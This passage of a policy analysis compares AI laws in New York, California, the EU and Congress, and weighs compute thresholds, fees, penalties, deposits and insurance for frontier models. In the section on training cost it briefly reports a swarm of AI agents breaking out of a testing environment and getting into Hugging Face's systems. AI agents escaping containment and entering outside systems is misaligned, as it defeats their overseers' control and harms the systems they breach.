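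Revenue is also easier to measure, because it appears in a company's accounts, whereas a company that owns its chips has to estimate what a training run cost. The old spending test would also have weakened as computing got cheaper. If prices keep falling at their recent rate, a $190 million training run will cost less than $100 million after two years. The law would then have stopped covering models trained with just over 10²⁶ operations, even though they would be no safer.

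But revenue shows how easily a company can afford to comply, and is a poor guide to its models. If a company with $600 million in revenue and a start-up with $60 million train identical models, only the first has to register. The start-up may even be better funded, since investors can give a company billions of dollars before it sells anything. A bill that New York legislators introduced in October 2026, known as RAISE Act 2.0, would close this gap by covering frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The legislature had dropped an earlier spending test, set at a tenth of that amount, less than a year before.

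### California, Europe and Congress

California's SB 53 has the same two thresholds as New York's law but does not require developers to register or pay a charge (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The European Union's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. The developer may argue that its model is safe enough to be exempt, and the Commission may classify a model trained with less computation as a systemic risk.

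| | New York | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
| Revenue test for the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Registration | Statement renewed every two years | None | Notice to the Commission |
| Charge to developers | Share of the regulator's costs | None | None |
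| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | Without undue delay |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress from late 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

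Licensing would bring back the shortage of reviewers, because an agency would have to examine every advanced model before approving it. Developers would wait in a queue, as patent applicants do. A fee could pay for more examiners, but the agency could not rely on it to keep the queue short by deterring applications, since a developer expecting to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from a model would pay almost any fee.

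### Training cost as a sign of risk

Regulators can't yet measure how dangerous a model might be, so a compute threshold uses the size of the training run, which they can measure, as a sign of that danger. Unlike a fee, the threshold doesn't charge anyone.

A developer knows before training starts how much computation it plans to use, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The timing matters because a model can do harm before its release. StateScoop reports that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A law that covered only released products could have applied too late. New York's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training a frontier model.

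The threshold also spares small developers, who won't cross it by accident because a training run that large costs $190 million. A run of that size is also hard to hide. Finishing one in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s running continuously, and the chip suppliers, the electricity company and hundreds of employees would know about it.

The threshold also doesn't have to measure danger accurately. In New York it only selects which developers must report on their models, and the large ones must then explain how they assess their models' abilities. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, and it is becoming more likely in three ways.

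If training methods keep improving at the rates in earlier studies, then in nine months to two and a half years developers will need only 10²⁵ operations to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today. They could then build such a model without reaching New York's threshold, and soon afterwards without reaching Europe's.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers instead of repeating the original training. A reader commenting on Zvi's *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a blog post about an earlier draft of the law, imagined a hedge fund intern distilling one of Meta's largest models for a couple of hundred dollars. The $5 million clause in the original law would have covered a serious attempt to copy a leading model, but not a project that cheap. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that California's definition never mentioned distillation. New York lost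 its clause when it adopted California's wording.

A model often does better on hard problems if it can reason for longer, but that computation doesn't count towards a training threshold. A developer can train a smaller model, stay below 10²⁶ operations, and use more computation each time someone runs it.

Updating the compute threshold doesn't solve the problem, because legislators would have to raise it to keep the law focused on the leading companies, which spend more on training every year, and lower it to keep covering the same abilities as methods improve. A training run at a threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs about $19 million today and would cost perhaps $8 million in two and a half years, which many more companies can afford.

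Someone also has to update the thresholds. In California, the Department of Technology may recommend new definitions to the legislature. New York's office can write rules to carry out the law and suggest changes in an annual report that begins in 2028, but the statute itself sets the 10²⁶ figure. The European approach is more flexible because the Commission can add a small but dangerous model without a new law. But the Commission first has to know that the model exists, and developers have no duty to report models below the threshold.

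RAISE Act 2.0 would add other signs of risk. Covered developers would report quarterly on how much of their AI research is automated, and would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk. State-licensed examiners would check companies' safety practices and risk assessments. The state would learn more from these measures than from a count of operations, but mostly about companies already large enough for the law to cover.

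### What a real screening fee would do

If a government charged a flat registration fee per model to discourage risky models, no single amount would suit both the largest and the smallest developers.

| Project | Cost of the project | $1,000 fee | $1 million fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting an open model | $500 | 200% of the cost | 2,000 times the cost |
| Small company training its own model | $1 million | 0.1% | 100% |
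| Frontier training run | $100 million | 0.001% | 1% |

A $1 million fee adds 1 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run. Delays and failed experiments can easily add more, so the fee would rarely change a developer's decision. A $1,000 fee, which a frontier developer wouldn't notice, triples the total cost of a $500 adaptation.

Most people who adapt open models do so for ordinary reasons, such as making one work better in a regional language. If 10,000 people a year adapted a model and ten of them intended to use it for crime, a $1,000 fee might lead thousands of the others to drop their projects. The ten criminals would go ahead without registering, so the fee would raise the share of criminals among the people who adapt models.

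A fee of 1 per cent of the training cost would scale with the project, at $5 for the adaptation and $1 million for the frontier run. But collecting $5 probably costs more than $5, and the fee would still depend on the cost of training instead of the danger, so a developer who found a way to build the same dangerous model with a tenth of the computation would pay a tenth of the fee.

A tax on expected harm would be better targeted. Under New York's law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage in a year, the expected harm is $1 million, and a $1 million tax would make the developer take it into account. If the chance were 1 in 100, the tax would be $10 million. But as with harmful flaw reports, a regulator that knew enough to set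 the tax would do better to order the developer of the riskier model to fix or withdraw it.

The largest developers can also outspend any fee that legislators are likely to set. Anthropic's computing bill for a single quarter of 2026 was nearly 10,000 times the $1 million fee. RAISE Act 2.0 would instead let New York's office limit the computing resources a developer uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Like a quota, such a limit would constrain developers regardless of their wealth.

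### When is it cheaper to hide?

Journals and patent offices offer applicants something they want. Registration mostly offers a developer the chance to avoid a penalty, so the participation rule takes a different form. A developer who thinks only about money registers when

*f* + *a* ≤ *d* · *P*

where *f* is the fee, *a* the cost of the paperwork, *d* the chance that the regulator detects an unregistered developer, and *P* the penalty. If the fee is $150,000 and the paperwork costs $50,000, registering costs $200,000. Against a $1 million fine, the chance of detection must be at least 20 per cent. Doubling the fee would raise that to 35 per cent.

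In New York, the office can charge an unregistered company $1,000 a day, after a hearing, and collect the company's unpaid share of the office's costs. If a large developer fails to file a required document, the attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, treats the disclosure statement as one of these documents. The original bill set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

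| Consequence of being caught after a year | Total | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Daily penalty and unpaid fee | $515,000 | 39% |
| $1 million fine alone | $1 million | 20% |
| Daily penalty, unpaid fee and $1 million fine | $1.5 million | 13% |
| $10 million fine, as in the original bill | $10 million | 2% |

For the companies that New York's law covers, any of these is probably enough. A business with $500 million in revenue and a frontier model is well known, so it would almost certainly be detected, and its absence from the public list would be obvious. The daily penalty is still weak because it adds up to only $365,000 a year, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the smallest covered company's revenue. A company that objected to registering on principle could afford to pay it indefinitely, unless the attorney general kept seeking larger fines.

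Penalties give small developers much less reason to register. Nobody is likely to notice someone who adapts an open model on a home computer. If the chance of detection is 1 per cent and registering costs $1,500 in fees and paperwork, the penalty must be at least $150,000 to make hiding as expensive as registering. But a person with $20,000 in savings can't pay that. The most they can expect to lose by hiding is 1 per cent of $20,000, or $200, so they are better off hiding if registration costs more than $200.

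The expected penalty for hiding a model also limits how much a fee can screen. Suppose hiding a model carries a 20 per cent chance of detection and a $1 million fine, for an expected penalty of $200,000. If registering costs $300,000, a developer whose model is worth $10 million will hide it rather than register it. The fee makes developers give up only models worth less to them than both the registration cost and the expected penalty. Here those are models worth under $200,000, and no frontier model is worth so little.

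A government that wanted small developers on a register would therefore have to make joining free and quick, and preferably useful. For example, it could send registered developers early warnings about security flaws. It could also raise the chance of detecting unregistered developers by requiring cloud companies or model-sharing sites to ask for a registration number. This would miss people who use their own computers, and sharing sites in other countries might not cooperate. New York's law avoids these problems by leaving small developers out, but the state then gets no information about them.

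### Renewal fees for models

Renewal fees lead owners to drop patents that earn little, and a government could try the same with AI models by charging an annual fee for each one. If a developer stops paying, the result depends on whether the developer still controls the model.

Many developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, so they can switch off a model that no longer earns enough to cover its fee. Suppose a model earns $10 million in its first year, $1 million in its second and $100,000 in its third, as customers move to newer ones. If the annual fee were $200,000, the developer would withdraw the model at the start of the third year. The regulator would have one fewer old model to keep track of, and the public would lose little, though researchers and customers who still depended on the model would lose access. But developers often withdraw old models anyway, so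 the fee would mainly bring the date forward, and it would not lead them to withdraw a dangerous model that was still popular.

Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone can then download and run it. A lapsed patent ends the owner's right to exclude others, but every copy of a published model continues to work after its registration lapses. When renewal is due, the developer may be earning nothing from the model and have a strong reason to stop paying. If it stops, nobody is responsible for answering the regulator's questions or reporting incidents, although people may keep using the model for years.

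A fee on published weights would have to be charged before release, while the developer can still decide not to publish. This loses the main advantage of renewal fees, because the developer doesn't yet know what other people will do with the model. The fee also couldn't be reduced if the model turned out to be harmless, unless the government refunded part of it.

New York's two-year renewal doesn't raise these problems because it applies to the company and not to each model. It is meant to keep the owners' names and contact details up to date.

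### Deposits and insurance

A refundable deposit could make developers pay according to the harm they cause. Suppose every developer of a frontier model puts down $10 million and gets it back after three years unless the model causes serious harm. A careful developer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such harm expects to lose $10,000, while a careless one with a 1 in 50 chance expects to lose $200,000.

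The government would have to pay interest. At 5 per cent a year, $10 million earns about $1.6 million in three years. If developers lost that interest, both would bear the same large cost, and the $190,000 difference between them would hardly matter.

Even with interest, the deposit is small compared with the harm. New York's law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at $1 billion in damage, and the deposit is only 1 per cent of that, so a developer with no other liability would still ignore 99 per cent of the harm. A $1 billion deposit would cover the full amount, but it is twice the annual revenue of the smallest company that has to register, so only the richest developers could continue, whether or not they were the safest.

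Compulsory insurance would avoid tying up so much money. For $1 billion in cover, an insurer would need about $1 million a year from a developer with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing that much damage, and $10 million from one with a 1 in 100 chance, before adding costs and profit. The insurer would have a reason to inspect developers carefully, since it would lose money by charging a dangerous one too little. The premium would work much like a tax on expected harm, except that an insurer would estimate the harm instead of a regulator.

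However, insurers would have few past disasters from which to calculate these chances. One flaw in a widely used model could also lead to thousands of claims at once, and the worst disasters could cost more than any insurer can pay. In that case, developers would still bear only part of the risk they create.

Insurance also depends on liability, because a company needs little cover for harm that it doesn't have to pay for. New York's law doesn't give victims a new right to sue, and it leaves developers free to argue that someone else caused the damage (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). That argument will be strongest when a model's weights are published, because a stranger may have removed its safeguards. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would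 give insurers a definite liability to cover.

Deposits and insurance could also discourage the reports that registration is meant to produce. If a developer loses $10 million whenever it reports a serious incident, it has a financial incentive to decide that the incident wasn't serious. The government could reduce this problem by keeping the deposit only when a developer conceals an incident or reports it late. A developer that reported within New York's 72-hour deadline would get its money back, but victims would have to seek compensation in some other way.
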